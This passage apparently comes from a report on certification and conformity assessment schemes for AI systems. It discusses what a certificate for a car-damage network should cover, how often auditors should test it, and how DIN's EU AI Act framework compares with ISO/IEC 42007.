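Trained models make several of these questions harder. For the car damage network, the scheme's designers would have to decide whether the certificate covers the network alone or also the appraisers who check its results, and which retraining ends the certificate. They would also have to decide whether an auditor sends test photographs every month or returns after two years, and whether a laboratory needs staff who can design new attacks. Two schemes with identical security criteria could offer very different assurance if their designers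 answered these questions differently.

A high-level framework is unlikely to contain attack limits or error rates. But it could make schemes easier to compare if it led their designers to answer the same questions in the same terms. A buyer could then see more quickly that A5 ends in an auditor's opinion while the TÜV programme ends in a certificate.

DIN's *AI Conformity assessment framework*, a separate project, describes a planned document on how to assess whether AI systems meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act. The document covers both of the Act's procedures, internal control by the provider and assessment with an outside body, and is mainly for providers of high-risk systems. The clinic with the osteoporosis tool could use it to organise its evidence before an outside body examines it, while ISO/IEC 42007 would be more useful to an organisation setting up a new certificate for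 X-ray software.
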